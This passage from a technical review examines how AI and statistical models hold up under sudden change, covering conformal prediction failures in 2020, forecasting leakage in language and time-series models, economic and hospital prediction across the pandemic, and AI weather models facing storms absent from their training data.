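A system can also warn its users or decline to answer. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 questions right, but declines 25 of them, including 15 that it would have got wrong. It then gives 70 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and withholds 10 that would have been right. This is worthwhile in a hospital where mistakes are very harmful and a doctor can take over, but not if nobody else can answer. A model that declines everything makes no mistakes, so a test should report the share of questions declined next to the error rate on the rest.

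Recovery time depends on the model, its operators and how quickly outcomes arrive, as it did at Instacart. A fairer comparison would give each model the same new data and record how much it needs to recover.

The last measure is the worst single error. A demand forecast that is wrong by 10 units on each of 100 days has the same average error as one that is exact on 99 days and wrong by 1,000 units on the other. A shop that could absorb the small daily errors might not survive the single large one. The worst error in a test tends to grow with the number of cases, so a fair comparison tests each model on the same number.

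### Effective robustness

Research on image classification produced an influential way of combining loss and level. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared 204 models on standard photographs and on new sets that differed from them. Among ordinary models, accuracy on the new sets rose predictably with accuracy on the standard one. The paper therefore asked whether a model did better than this trend predicts, and called the difference effective robustness:

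$$\rho(f) = A_Q(f) - \beta\big(A_P(f)\big)$$

Here $A_P(f)$ and $A_Q(f)$ are the model's accuracy before and after the shift, and $\beta$ gives the post-shift accuracy that the trend predicts for an ordinary model with the same $A_P$.

Suppose ordinary models with 95% standard accuracy keep 82% after the shift, and those with 85% keep 70%. The model that fell from 95% to 80% then has an effective robustness of −2 points, and the one that fell from 85% to 78% has +8. The second result would interest a researcher because something besides standard accuracy protects that model. But a user would still get more right answers from the first model after the shift.

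To address this problem, the paper added a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much a change to a model's training raises its accuracy under shift. It argued that a useful change should improve both measures. Few models at the time achieved this, and none scored high on both.

Later studies suggest that pretraining on more data and changing a model's architecture can both help. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that pretraining raised a small image network's average accuracy from 62% to 82% on artificial datasets, but only from 54% to 62% on real-world ones. The most difficult shifts involved spurious correlations, in which a feature accompanies the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to it, as when searches for high-school basketball coincided with flu. *CLIMP* (2026) describes an image model with an unusual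 architecture that beat an older model trained on 167 times as much data, but on only one of five test sets.

### Prediction sets that stopped containing the answer

Conformal prediction is a popular way to express a model's uncertainty. It replaces a single best guess with a set of possible answers, or an interval for numerical answers, built to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

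To build the sets, an operator takes cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on and, for each one, adds up the model's probabilities from the likeliest option down to the true one. If this running total is at most 0.97 in 90% of the cases, the set for a new case includes every option whose running total is at most 0.97. About 90% of new sets will contain the true option if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

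Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested whether this guarantee held during the pandemic. The models predicted eight fields of supply-chain records, such as an order's payment terms. Lee trained them on records from before February 2020 and set the thresholds on half of the records from February to July 2020. The table gives coverage, the share of sets that contained the true value, for the other half and for records from after July. Each figure is an average over 50 models that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

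| Field to predict | Options | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Points lost | Points lost in a 2019 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 0.0 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 0.5 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 2.0 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 1.8 |
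| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column shows a placebo test, which repeats the procedure on a period without a pandemic. Lee trained models on 2018, set the thresholds on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second half. For seven of the eight fields, the loss was 6 to 143 times smaller than in 2020, and for the sales office field it was no different. The placebo models had a shorter training period, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap this large is good evidence that ordinary ageing did not cause the worst losses.

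The models also had an avoidable weakness. To predict shipping conditions and sales groups, they relied most on the order's document number, and almost none of the numbers in the test records had appeared in the training data. But new orders presumably get new numbers every year, so this can't fully explain why the 2020 models did so much worse than the 2019 ones.

The three worst cases degraded ungracefully in almost every way. The models became more confident as coverage collapsed, so monitoring their confidence would have been falsely reassuring. Three standard shift detectors flagged all eight fields, including the sales office, and the strength of their signal was almost no guide to how much coverage a model had lost. Retraining every quarter recovered about 19 points for shipping conditions, in a single run, but only 2 for sales groups. A method that widens the sets after each miss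 restored much of the lost coverage, but its sets for sales groups included 74–89% of the 459 options, too many to be of much use to anyone processing an order.

For shipping points, coverage fell by an average of 18.5 percentage points, but the median loss was only 1.2 because most of the 50 models were fine and a few failed badly. A developer could not have identified the failing models from their coverage before the shift. The trend that made effective robustness useful for image accuracy was missing here too. Coverage ranged from 84% to nearly 100% before the shift and from 12% to nearly 100% after it.

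### Consistency on easy questions

A general model can have a very high average score and still fail in ways that surprise its users. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, in which the names, order or layout change but the reasoning required stays the same.

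The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required 16 right answers in a row, four to each question in a family, the average fell to 86%. They estimated this from six attempts at each question. If a model gets question $j$ right $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A model that makes one mistake in the 24 attempts has a single-try accuracy of 96% on that family but a score of only $5/15$, or 33%. The score therefore magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency.

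If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes clustered on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. These questions were hard to predict. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so a developer who tested a single wording would often have missed the problem.

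These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because at least one earlier model had failed each question. The top models were also more accurate on a single try than people, who got 91% of the original questions right. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether people answer consistently over repeated attempts.

The exam measures reliability on small variations, a much milder challenge than a pandemic, but one kind of mistake is relevant to larger shifts. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the question had changed a crucial detail. A model could make the same mistake in a new situation that closely resembles an old one.

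The models rarely declined to answer. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Such hedging is a useful warning only if a model does it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether Anthropic's models gave users better warning.

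### Why today's language models can't easily retake 2020

Giving today's general models data up to February 2020 and asking them to forecast what happened next would be a test compromised by leakage. These models were trained on text about the pandemic, so they may forecast well by recalling what happened, which would make it unfair to compare them with the narrow models that failed that year.

In July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock ticker and the date, and asked whether the price had gone up. The model assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. It also assigned a 97% probability to Amazon having increased its investment spending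 in the third quarter of 2020, which was correct.

Across many companies, the model often gave a definite answer for dates before its training cutoff in December 2023 and almost never for dates in the following year. This recall also affected its forecasts from real news headlines, which predicted the next day's share price better for the companies and dates where the model reported recalling the outcome. This advantage disappeared after the cutoff.

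Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can ignore what they know when told to. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions came before all nine models' knowledge cutoffs, and the outcomes of the other 276 came after. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast both groups about equally well. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score.

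The later questions may have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data ran to about the end of the year, had a considerably better score of 0.136. On questions that neither model could have known about, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. This is convincing evidence of leakage, but it comes from one pair of models and doesn't prove that leakage explains the full 52%.

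Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not solve the problem. Models trained specifically to reason had a larger gap than the other models (0.097 against 0.067), but someone who read their explanations would have thought the instruction had worked, because 98.8% of the explanations did not mention later events.

The instruction worked best for business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress. Few events have had more coverage than the pandemic, so it is probably one of the worst subjects for this kind of test.

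### Leakage in models that forecast numbers

General forecasting models learn from large collections of time series, such as electricity demand or share prices, and developers apply them to new series without further training. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that test information can leak into the training data. Leakage is direct if the training data contained the test series, and indirect if it contained other series that the same events affected. For example, a model trained on German share prices from the March 2020 crash has learned something about the American market that month, even if its training data included no American share prices.

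To measure indirect leakage, the researchers trained two versions of a small model on 484 series, including seven stock indices not used in the test. The stock data ended in December 2019 for the first version and continued through 2020 for the second. Neither version was trained on the S&P 500, the American index they had to forecast. Up to 1 May 2020, the average error was about 217 points for the first version and 190 for the second, or 12% lower. The second version did better in eight of ten runs, by up to 37%. After 1 May the two versions' errors were almost equal, as we would expect if the advantage came from training on data that included the crash.

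In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) looked for direct leakage in Chronos, a widely used forecasting model, and found none. They compared 299 stretches of American rain-gauge data that were in its training files with 300 from nearby gauges that were not. Chronos found the data it had trained on slightly harder to forecast, but so did five other models that had apparently trained on neither group. After adjusting for difficulty, they estimated that having seen the exact data could have improved Chronos's score by at most 5% to 6%. The study could reliably detect only an effect of 11.5% or more, so the 5% to 6% limit depends on the measured difference having been in the opposite direction from the one leakage would produce.

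The two results are compatible. Meyer and colleagues measured the indirect benefit, which should largely cancel out of Yang's comparison because gauges in both groups recorded the same storms. The studies also use different scores. Meyer's is an average error in index points, while Yang's depends on how much probability the model assigned to what happened.

Yang and colleagues also showed why direct leakage was so small. They planted copies of rainfall records in the training data of six models and counted how many exposures to a copy each model needed before its forecasts of that record noticeably improved. Five needed between 8 and 80 exposures, and the sixth showed no effect after 320. Chronos's original training had included each day of the real records about once. A worldwide shock could leave a stronger trace because it appears in many series at once. One family of models, TimesFM,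 also benefited from near-copies and from blends of the planted records with others, so indirect leakage is a particular concern for that family.

Meyer and colleagues propose testing models only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This is the safest way to rank models, but it can't show how much leakage inflated earlier scores, because the new data may also be easier or harder to forecast. In Yang's study, rainfall from after Chronos's release was easier to forecast, by about twice the difference between the two groups of gauges.

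The choice of score can also hide differences between models. About 73% of the days in the rainfall data were dry, so the median forecast was usually zero. Small and large versions of Chronos had exactly the same score on one common measure of error in more than 97% of the test stretches. A test of graceful degradation based on that measure would have made the versions look equally robust even if they weren't.

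### Models whose training stops at a date

A cleaner remedy is to train a language model only on text from before the event. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers selected web pages by the date a crawler saved them, which excluded text written or edited later.

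Models also need examples of how to follow instructions. Developers often get these from a modern chatbot, which could leak recent knowledge into the training data. Yan and colleagues had a modern model write question-and-answer pairs from each year's documents, then rejected any pair that used words not in its source document, apart from simple connecting words.

Researchers can use such a series to measure leakage by giving the same task to an early model and a late one. In a test on 61,290 news headlines, researchers had each year's headlines rated by the model from the year before, then had them all rated by the 2024 model. A typical change in a headline's rating went with a difference of 0.28 percentage points in the next day's share price for the earlier models and 0.33 for the 2024 model. Better training data could explain some of the gap, but a further analysis found that the 2024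 model's extra information predicted returns by itself.

Strict cutoffs are hard to enforce for older text. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had to remove library stamps and catalogue notes that later owners had added to scanned books. They report that another model, with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the American president of 1936.

These models are less capable than modern ones. The 2024 DatedGPT scored 23.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that current language models score above 90%. The 1913 model got 43% of easy school science questions right, while a modern model with just over half as many parameters got 77%.

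DatedGPT's low scores mainly reflect its small size and small budget. Models of similar size without a strict cutoff did little better on MMLU, and across seven tests the 2013 version averaged 39.4% against 41.8% for the 2024 version. So if the 2019 version failed to predict the spring of 2020, we would learn little about how a frontier model would have performed. Weather researchers can withhold the strongest storms from a model's training data, but it is much harder to remove every trace of the pandemic from a frontier model's training text. A company could train a frontier-sized model on text that stops in 2019, but it would have to pay for a full training run to get a model with no information about the past seven years.

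## General and narrow models in economic and medical prediction

Most evidence on how general models perform after sudden change comes from models much smaller than a frontier language model. Some forecast economic figures, and others predict hospital patients' outcomes. Narrow models exist for the same tasks, so researchers can test both kinds on the same cases.

### Arguments for and against breadth

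Broad training leaves fewer situations that are new to a model. A model fitted to one shop's sales since 2015 has no example of demand halving within a week, but a general forecasting model may have learned from thousands of series, some of which fell suddenly for other reasons. Such training clearly helps in ordinary conditions. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares models on 97 forecasting tasks from a public benchmark. Each score is the model's error divided by the error of a rule that repeats the value from one season earlier. Three general models, with no further training for these tasks, scored between 0.485 and 0.516, while the best narrower model scored 0.816.

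General models can also adjust to new conditions without retraining, whereas Instacart's engineers had to retrain their model before it could account for empty shelves. A general forecasting model takes the recent history of a series as its input, so its next forecast can reflect yesterday's collapse in sales without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Further training can even make forecasts worse. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites an experiment in which other economists trained a general model, Chronos-2, on a short run of American economic data. Most of its forecasts became less accurate, apparently because the model fitted the quirks of that short run and lost some of what it had learned from its broader data.

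However, a forecast that just repeats the last value also adjusts to a new level after one observation, and it needs no training. A general model has to beat that forecast during a shock before we can attribute any of its success to its breadth.

The main argument against breadth is that even broad data contains no examples of a truly new regime. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (Jeong, Jabbour and colleagues, 2024) records a workshop participant's point that collecting more patient data doesn't solve the problem when doctors introduce a new medication. No earlier patient took the drug, so earlier records can't show its effects, however many there are. A defender of general models could answer that new drugs resemble old ones, and that a model with data on hundreds of drugs will predict a new drug's effects better than a model with data on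 three. The disagreement is largely about how much new regimes have in common with old ones, which probably varies by case.

Developers can also train a model on data in which the causal relations between variables shift over time. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) did this in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, training a general model for tables of data on millions of such artificial datasets. In tests on 18 datasets, eight of them artificial, the model reached an accuracy of 0.744 on data from later periods, against 0.688 for the strongest rival. That is a substantial gain, but the method estimates how a relation has been changing and projects that change forward, and in January 2020 there was no such change to project.

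### New Zealand's GDP from 2017 to 2024

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) provides the most direct comparison across the pandemic. It tested seven general models from the TimeGPT, Chronos and Moirai families on annual growth rates for New Zealand's economy and three of its sectors. These rates compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Each quarter, a model received only the past values of one series and forecast the next value zero-shot, meaning without further training. The paper compared these forecasts with those from a rule that repeats the last value and from ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its own past.

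For national GDP, the results for Moirai-large, one of the most accurate general models, were as follows.

| | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, Moirai-large | 0.15 points | 2.54 points |
| Average error, repeating the last value | about 0.4 points | 6.42 points |
| Scaled error, Moirai-large | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Scaled error, repeating the last value | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Moirai's scaled error barely changed during the pandemic, even though its actual error grew by a factor of about 17. Scaled error is the average error divided by the typical error from repeating earlier values of the series. The published figures imply that this typical error was about $0.15/0.34 \approx 0.44$ points before the pandemic and $2.54/0.37 \approx 6.9$ points during it, so it grew about 16-fold, nearly as much as Moirai's own error.

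Moirai lost about 2.4 points of accuracy and the simple rule lost about 6, though proportionally the two degraded about equally. A finance ministry planning a budget would care about the points, and would have good reason to prefer Moirai. But Moirai was already ahead by a similar proportion in the calm years, so these figures don't show any special ability to handle a shock.

Moirai-large's lead over the simple rule in 2020–2022 is itself uncertain. A Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether one forecaster's errors are smaller than another's by more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of 0.104, above the usual 0.05 threshold. None of the seven general models beat the rule at the 0.05 level in any of the four series during those years. The period has only twelve quarters, and a few enormous errors dominate them, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

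Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that general models recovered their accuracy faster than classical ones. That fits the Moirai family, but TimeGPT did badly after the pandemic. Its scaled error on national GDP rose from 0.82 in 2020–2022 to 2.52 in 2023–2024, when repeating the last value scored 0.87. The paper describes a tendency to overshoot once a shock subsides, because the extreme figures are still in the history that the model uses. Across 200 random stretches of the data, error also climbed faster with volatility for Moirai-large than for the smaller Moirai-base.

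### Could leakage explain Moirai's lead?

Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the general models may have been trained on the test series. There is reason to suspect this, because Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024) note in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* that Moirai's listed training data include many of the American series they wanted to forecast. Yet Moirai-large did no better on the American series than a simple formula that predicts each month's value from the previous month's. Across 120 series from 1985 to 2019, its typical error was 0.999 times the formula's for forecasts one month ahead and 1.001 times for a year ahead. It is odd that the same model cut errors by about 60% in New Zealand.

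Part of the gap could come from the arithmetic of annual growth rates. Suppose a country produces 100 units every quarter, drops to 90 for one quarter and then returns to 100. Its annual growth rate falls from zero to −10%, returns to zero for three quarters, jumps to +11.1% when the low quarter becomes the base for comparison, and then returns to zero. Repeating the last value gives errors of 10, 10, 0, 0, 11.1 and 11.1 points, or about 42 in total. A forecaster who missed the initial fall but expected both the recovery and the jump a year later would have a total error of only 10 points. A model could therefore beat the simple rule by a wide margin in 2020–2022 without leakage and without foreseeing the pandemic.

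That can't be the whole explanation. There was no such echo in 2017–2019, when Moirai's error was already about a third of the rule's. ARIMA and TimeGPT also used the same growth figures, but their scaled errors in the pandemic were 0.98 and 0.82, far above 0.37. Leakage, or some fault in the test, seems at least as likely as skill. The forecast for the June 2020 quarter would help to settle this. New Zealand's growth figures up to March 2020 gave no indication of how far output would fall in the next three months, so an uncontaminated model with only those figures should have missed that quarter by roughly as much as the simple rule did.

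Economic data can also leak in a less obvious way, because statistics offices revise them. *MACROCAST* (Carriero and colleagues) cites research in which revisions to GDP growth averaged more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A model that learns from the revised figures has information that no forecaster had at the time. In another result from New Zealand, Moirai-base had a smaller error than two of the central bank's own models between 2009 and 2019 (0.27 against 0.49 and 0.63, in points of quarterly growth), but the bank had made its forecasts in real time, while Moirai appears to have worked from figures published later.

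*MACROCAST* is an attempt to remove both problems. Carriero and colleagues first trained a small general model, with about one million parameters, on some ten million artificial series that included sudden steps, spikes and switches between regimes. They then trained it on simulations from economic models fitted only to figures available at the time of each forecast. The model beat the month-to-month formula for about 80% of the combinations of series and forecast length, and it matched or beat Chronos-2. Broad training can therefore help without any leakage, even if the breadth is artificial. However, the 80% figure covers the whole test period, so it is weak evidence of how well the model did in the pandemic months.

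The paper also mentions two encouraging results from other economists about crises. Chronos-2 had its largest lead over a standard economic model in crisis periods, and a model from the Bank for International Settlements correctly predicted that the inflation surge of 2021 would last. Neither study ruled out both kinds of leakage.

Narrow models do better when judged by their worst errors. In the comparison on 120 American series, Carriero and colleagues found that zero-shot models occasionally produced forecasts no economist would accept. For forecasts one month ahead, Moirai-large's error on its worst series was 1.44 times the simple formula's, and that of Lag-Llama, another general model, was 7.27 times. The ratio was at most 1.16 for a Bayesian vector autoregression, a standard economic model that predicts many series from one another's recent values. Using Moirai only to predict this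 model's remaining errors lowered the worst ratio to 1.14 and made the typical error a little lower than with either model alone. These results stop in December 2019. General models did relatively better in 2020–2022, but their training data included the pandemic.

### Patient records at Stanford

In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023), Guo, Steinberg and colleagues compared two ways of summarising a patient's record at Stanford's hospitals. For the general version, they trained a neural network to predict the medical codes for a patient's next day of care from the codes for all earlier days. The network turned each record into 800 numbers, which a simple logistic regression used to predict an outcome such as a transfer to intensive care. The narrow version gave the same kind of regression a long list of yes-or-no facts, such as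 whether the patient had received a certain drug in the past week. The researchers trained both regressions on admissions from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on later years.

| Outcome | Later years | AUROC lost, general version | AUROC lost, narrow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care admission | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Stay of a week or more | average over 2013–2021 | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

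The general version held up much better on two outcomes and worse on the third, readmission, which was also the only outcome on which it did not rank patients better to begin with. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network's summary captures something about patients that lasts longer than the individual codes. If so, the advantage should depend on whether the outcome is related to what the summary captures, which a hospital can't know in advance.

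The researchers also trained the same kind of network from scratch on each outcome, without the broad first stage. The pretrained version ranked patients at least as well in every comparison, but neither version was clearly better calibrated. For deaths and long stays in 2017–2021, the pretrained version's probabilities were less accurate. This matters if a hospital acts on the probabilities themselves, but not if it only ranks its patients.

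Only about a third of the period from 2017 to August 2021 fell during the pandemic, so most of the decline in the table could be ordinary ageing of the models. In a second experiment, which was closer to a test of the pandemic, the researchers trained the regressions on admissions from 2009 to 2019 and tested them on 2020 and 2021. Transformers, one type of network, generally got better at ranking patients in the later years as the records used for pretraining increased from 36,000 patients to 1.8 million. For long stays and intensive care, replacing the narrow version with the largest general one corrected more decisions than it made wrong. But the larger sets of records also extended closer to 2020, so the benefit may have come partly from more recent data.

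"General" means much less here than it does for a chatbot. The largest network had 42 million parameters and learned only from coded records at one medical centre, so it could not use what doctors elsewhere were writing about COVID-19 in March 2020.

### Narrow models that can predict new extremes

Some narrow models failed in 2020 because they couldn't predict values outside the range of their training data, regardless of how much data they had. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts a new case into a group of similar past cases and predicts the group's average. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so if hours worked in a country have never fallen by more than 3% in a month, a random forest trained on that history can't predict a fall of 10%, whatever its inputs.

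Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, studied this limit using 112 monthly indicators of the British economy. One of their remedies keeps the trees but replaces the average in each group with a small linear equation. The trees still group the present month with similar past months, while the equation can extend a relation past the largest value on record. Flexible models that could extrapolate in ways like this became highly competitive during the pandemic. Some forests with linear equations predicted unprecedented values for hours worked without falsely predicting collapses in employment and house prices.

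The limit on ordinary forests has some value as a safeguard, because it stops them from predicting absurd values. Over the whole test period, ordinary forests were among the best models for the British labour market. Removing the limit involves a trade-off, because a model that can predict a record fall can also predict one that doesn't happen. An engineer can choose the model's form without a large and varied training set.

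### Unseen inputs in simulated systems

Tests on real economies do not separate the effects of a model's breadth from those of its form and of leakage. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this difficulty by using simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task gave a forecaster a history of several changes to certain inputs and the effect of each change on a target, such as a computer's workload. The forecaster then had to forecast the target under one more change. In half of the design the new change repeated an old one, and in the other half it pushed the inputs beyond any value in the history.

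The score, called skill, is the share of a naive forecast's error that the model removes. The naive forecast repeats the last value.

| Model | Skill, repeated inputs | Skill, unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL, a general forecasting model | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost, decision trees fitted to each task | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression fitted to each task | 49.0% | −6.7% |

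The two language models, which received the numbers as text, stayed well ahead of the narrow models on unseen inputs and lost fewer points. This is the best evidence so far that generality helps with inputs outside the data at hand. However, the narrow models were deliberately basic, and a competent engineer would have built better ones. Ashok and colleagues did not tune them, and they predicted each value only from the inputs at that moment, without using the target's recent values.

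XGBoost's collapse is unsurprising because its trees can't extrapolate beyond their training data. Linear regression can extrapolate, but it did even worse because it extends a straight line where the true relation may bend. Extrapolating therefore helps only if the model has roughly the right shape for the relation.

Performance fell furthest when several inputs changed together. With one input beyond its usual range, both language models had a skill of about 75%. With five, Claude Opus 4.8 dropped to 19% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15%, while the best forecasting model reached 27%. On repeated inputs, the number of inputs made hardly any difference. A pandemic moves many inputs at once, so the scores for five are probably the better guide. More examples of past changes raised Claude's skill on unseen inputs from 24% to 58%, but an unprecedented event has few such examples.

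In other respects, forecasting on the benchmark is much easier than it was in 2020. The relation between inputs and target never changes within a task, so the benchmark has covariate shift without concept shift. The forecaster also receives the exact future inputs. Before making a forecast, a retailer in March 2020 would have had to guess how long shops would stay shut.

### Telling a model that conditions have changed

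An operator who knows about a change may be able to help a general model without retraining it. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, first worked out what an ideal forecaster would do if the rule behind a series changed at an unknown time. It would consider every possible date $k$ for the change, make a forecast $m_k$ from the data after that date alone, and combine the forecasts:

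$$\hat{y} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, m_k$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the probability, given the data so far, that the change happened at $k$. Suppose a shop sells 100 loaves a day for ten days, then 60 and 62. If nothing has changed, the best forecast is the average of all twelve days, about 94. If sales changed two days ago, the best forecast is the average of the last two days, 61. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that nothing changed and a 90% chance that sales changed two days ago would predict about 64. Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can approximate this calculation to any desired accuracy, under assumptions that include linear relations and a single change.

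They then trained small transformers on artificial series and varied the information each was given about the date of the change. Every version's error jumped at the change. A version given the date in advance stopped relying on the old data in time, and its error rose only to the level of a forecaster starting with no data. The others kept applying the old rule, and their errors were almost ten times as large. A version given the date one step late recovered at once, while those never given it needed several more observations. Knowing the date therefore prevents the worst errors, but no model can learn the new rule before data from it arrive. Old data can still help if the two rules are related. When the new rule was nearly the reverse of the old one in every series, the transformers learned to use the old data to predict the new.

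The approach also worked on real data. The researchers used episodes from Thai disease records between 1980 and 2021 in which a government policy change altered the course of a disease. A pretrained model for tabular data forecast three steps ahead, using the other episodes as examples. Adding each observation's distance from the policy change cut the error by about 25% for forecasts made just before the change. The advantage faded afterwards because the change was then clear from the new data. A similar addition reduced errors in forecasts of American interest rates and share prices around central-bank announcements.

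Every version of the model in the Thai study also received the direction in which the policy would push the disease, which made its task much easier. In March 2020, operators knew when a lockdown began and could often guess the direction of its effect, as with online grocery orders. The direction was much less obvious for measures such as the rate of hospital infections.

A language model might pick up the date and the direction from the news, without an operator supplying them. Carriero and colleagues mention a 2023 paper by Bybee, who gave a language model old Wall Street Journal articles and used its answers to construct a history of economic expectations. Because a model's training data may include what happened after old articles were published, a cleaner test would use a shock from after its knowledge cutoff. Researchers would give two copies of the model the same economic figures as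 the shock unfolded, but only one would also get each day's news. The news could provide a head start. New Zealand's papers reported the lockdown in March 2020, months before the statistics office could publish a growth figure for the June quarter.

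## Weather models facing records absent from their training

The tests on economic figures were hard to interpret because of leakage, revised statistics and a shock that lasted only a few quarters. Weather forecasting avoids most of these problems. Researchers can remove the strongest storms from a model's training data and retrain it. Instruments measure temperature, wind and pressure around the world, so forecasters learn within days whether they were right. AI models can also be compared with physics-based models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and use physical laws to calculate, step by step, how air, heat and moisture move through it.

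An AI weather model instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, often six hours later. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. The two approaches are therefore not fully separate. AI models also generally start their forecasts from conditions estimated by a physics-based system, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out.

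Air in a record heatwave follows the same equations as air on any other day, so record weather is close to pure covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. When shoppers changed their behavior in 2020, both changed. Tests on record weather therefore isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

### Storms removed from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on different selections of ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, the strongest. The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, measured in hectopascals (hPa), the stronger it is. The researchers tested every version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all of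 which had central pressures that fell below 970 hPa in ERA5.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About as good |
| Category 3–5 cyclones removed everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 cyclones removed from one ocean basin | Pressure falls well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

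Removing the strong cyclones everywhere also removed about a quarter of the data. The second row shows that having less data did no harm by itself.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. Each selection of training data produced 255 forecasts of the storm, from five trained copies of the model and 51 slightly different starting conditions. With the full data, the pressure fell below 970 hPa in nearly all the forecasts, about a day late. Without strong cyclones in the training data, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. This version also predicted weakening when its forecasts started from storms already stronger than any tropical cyclone left in its training data.

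The model trained on reduced data predicted ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the version trained on full data. A forecasting centre that looked only at average scores could not have told the two apart. When the model failed on a strong cyclone, it predicted a moderate storm and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

The last row of the table is more encouraging. Models trained without strong cyclones in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic still predicted that every storm tested there would intensify. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as with the full data. But strong storms outside the tropics, which remained in all the training sets and reach equally low pressures, did not help. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing moisture,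 so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. FourCastNet could apply what it learned in one ocean to another, but only for storms that worked the same way.

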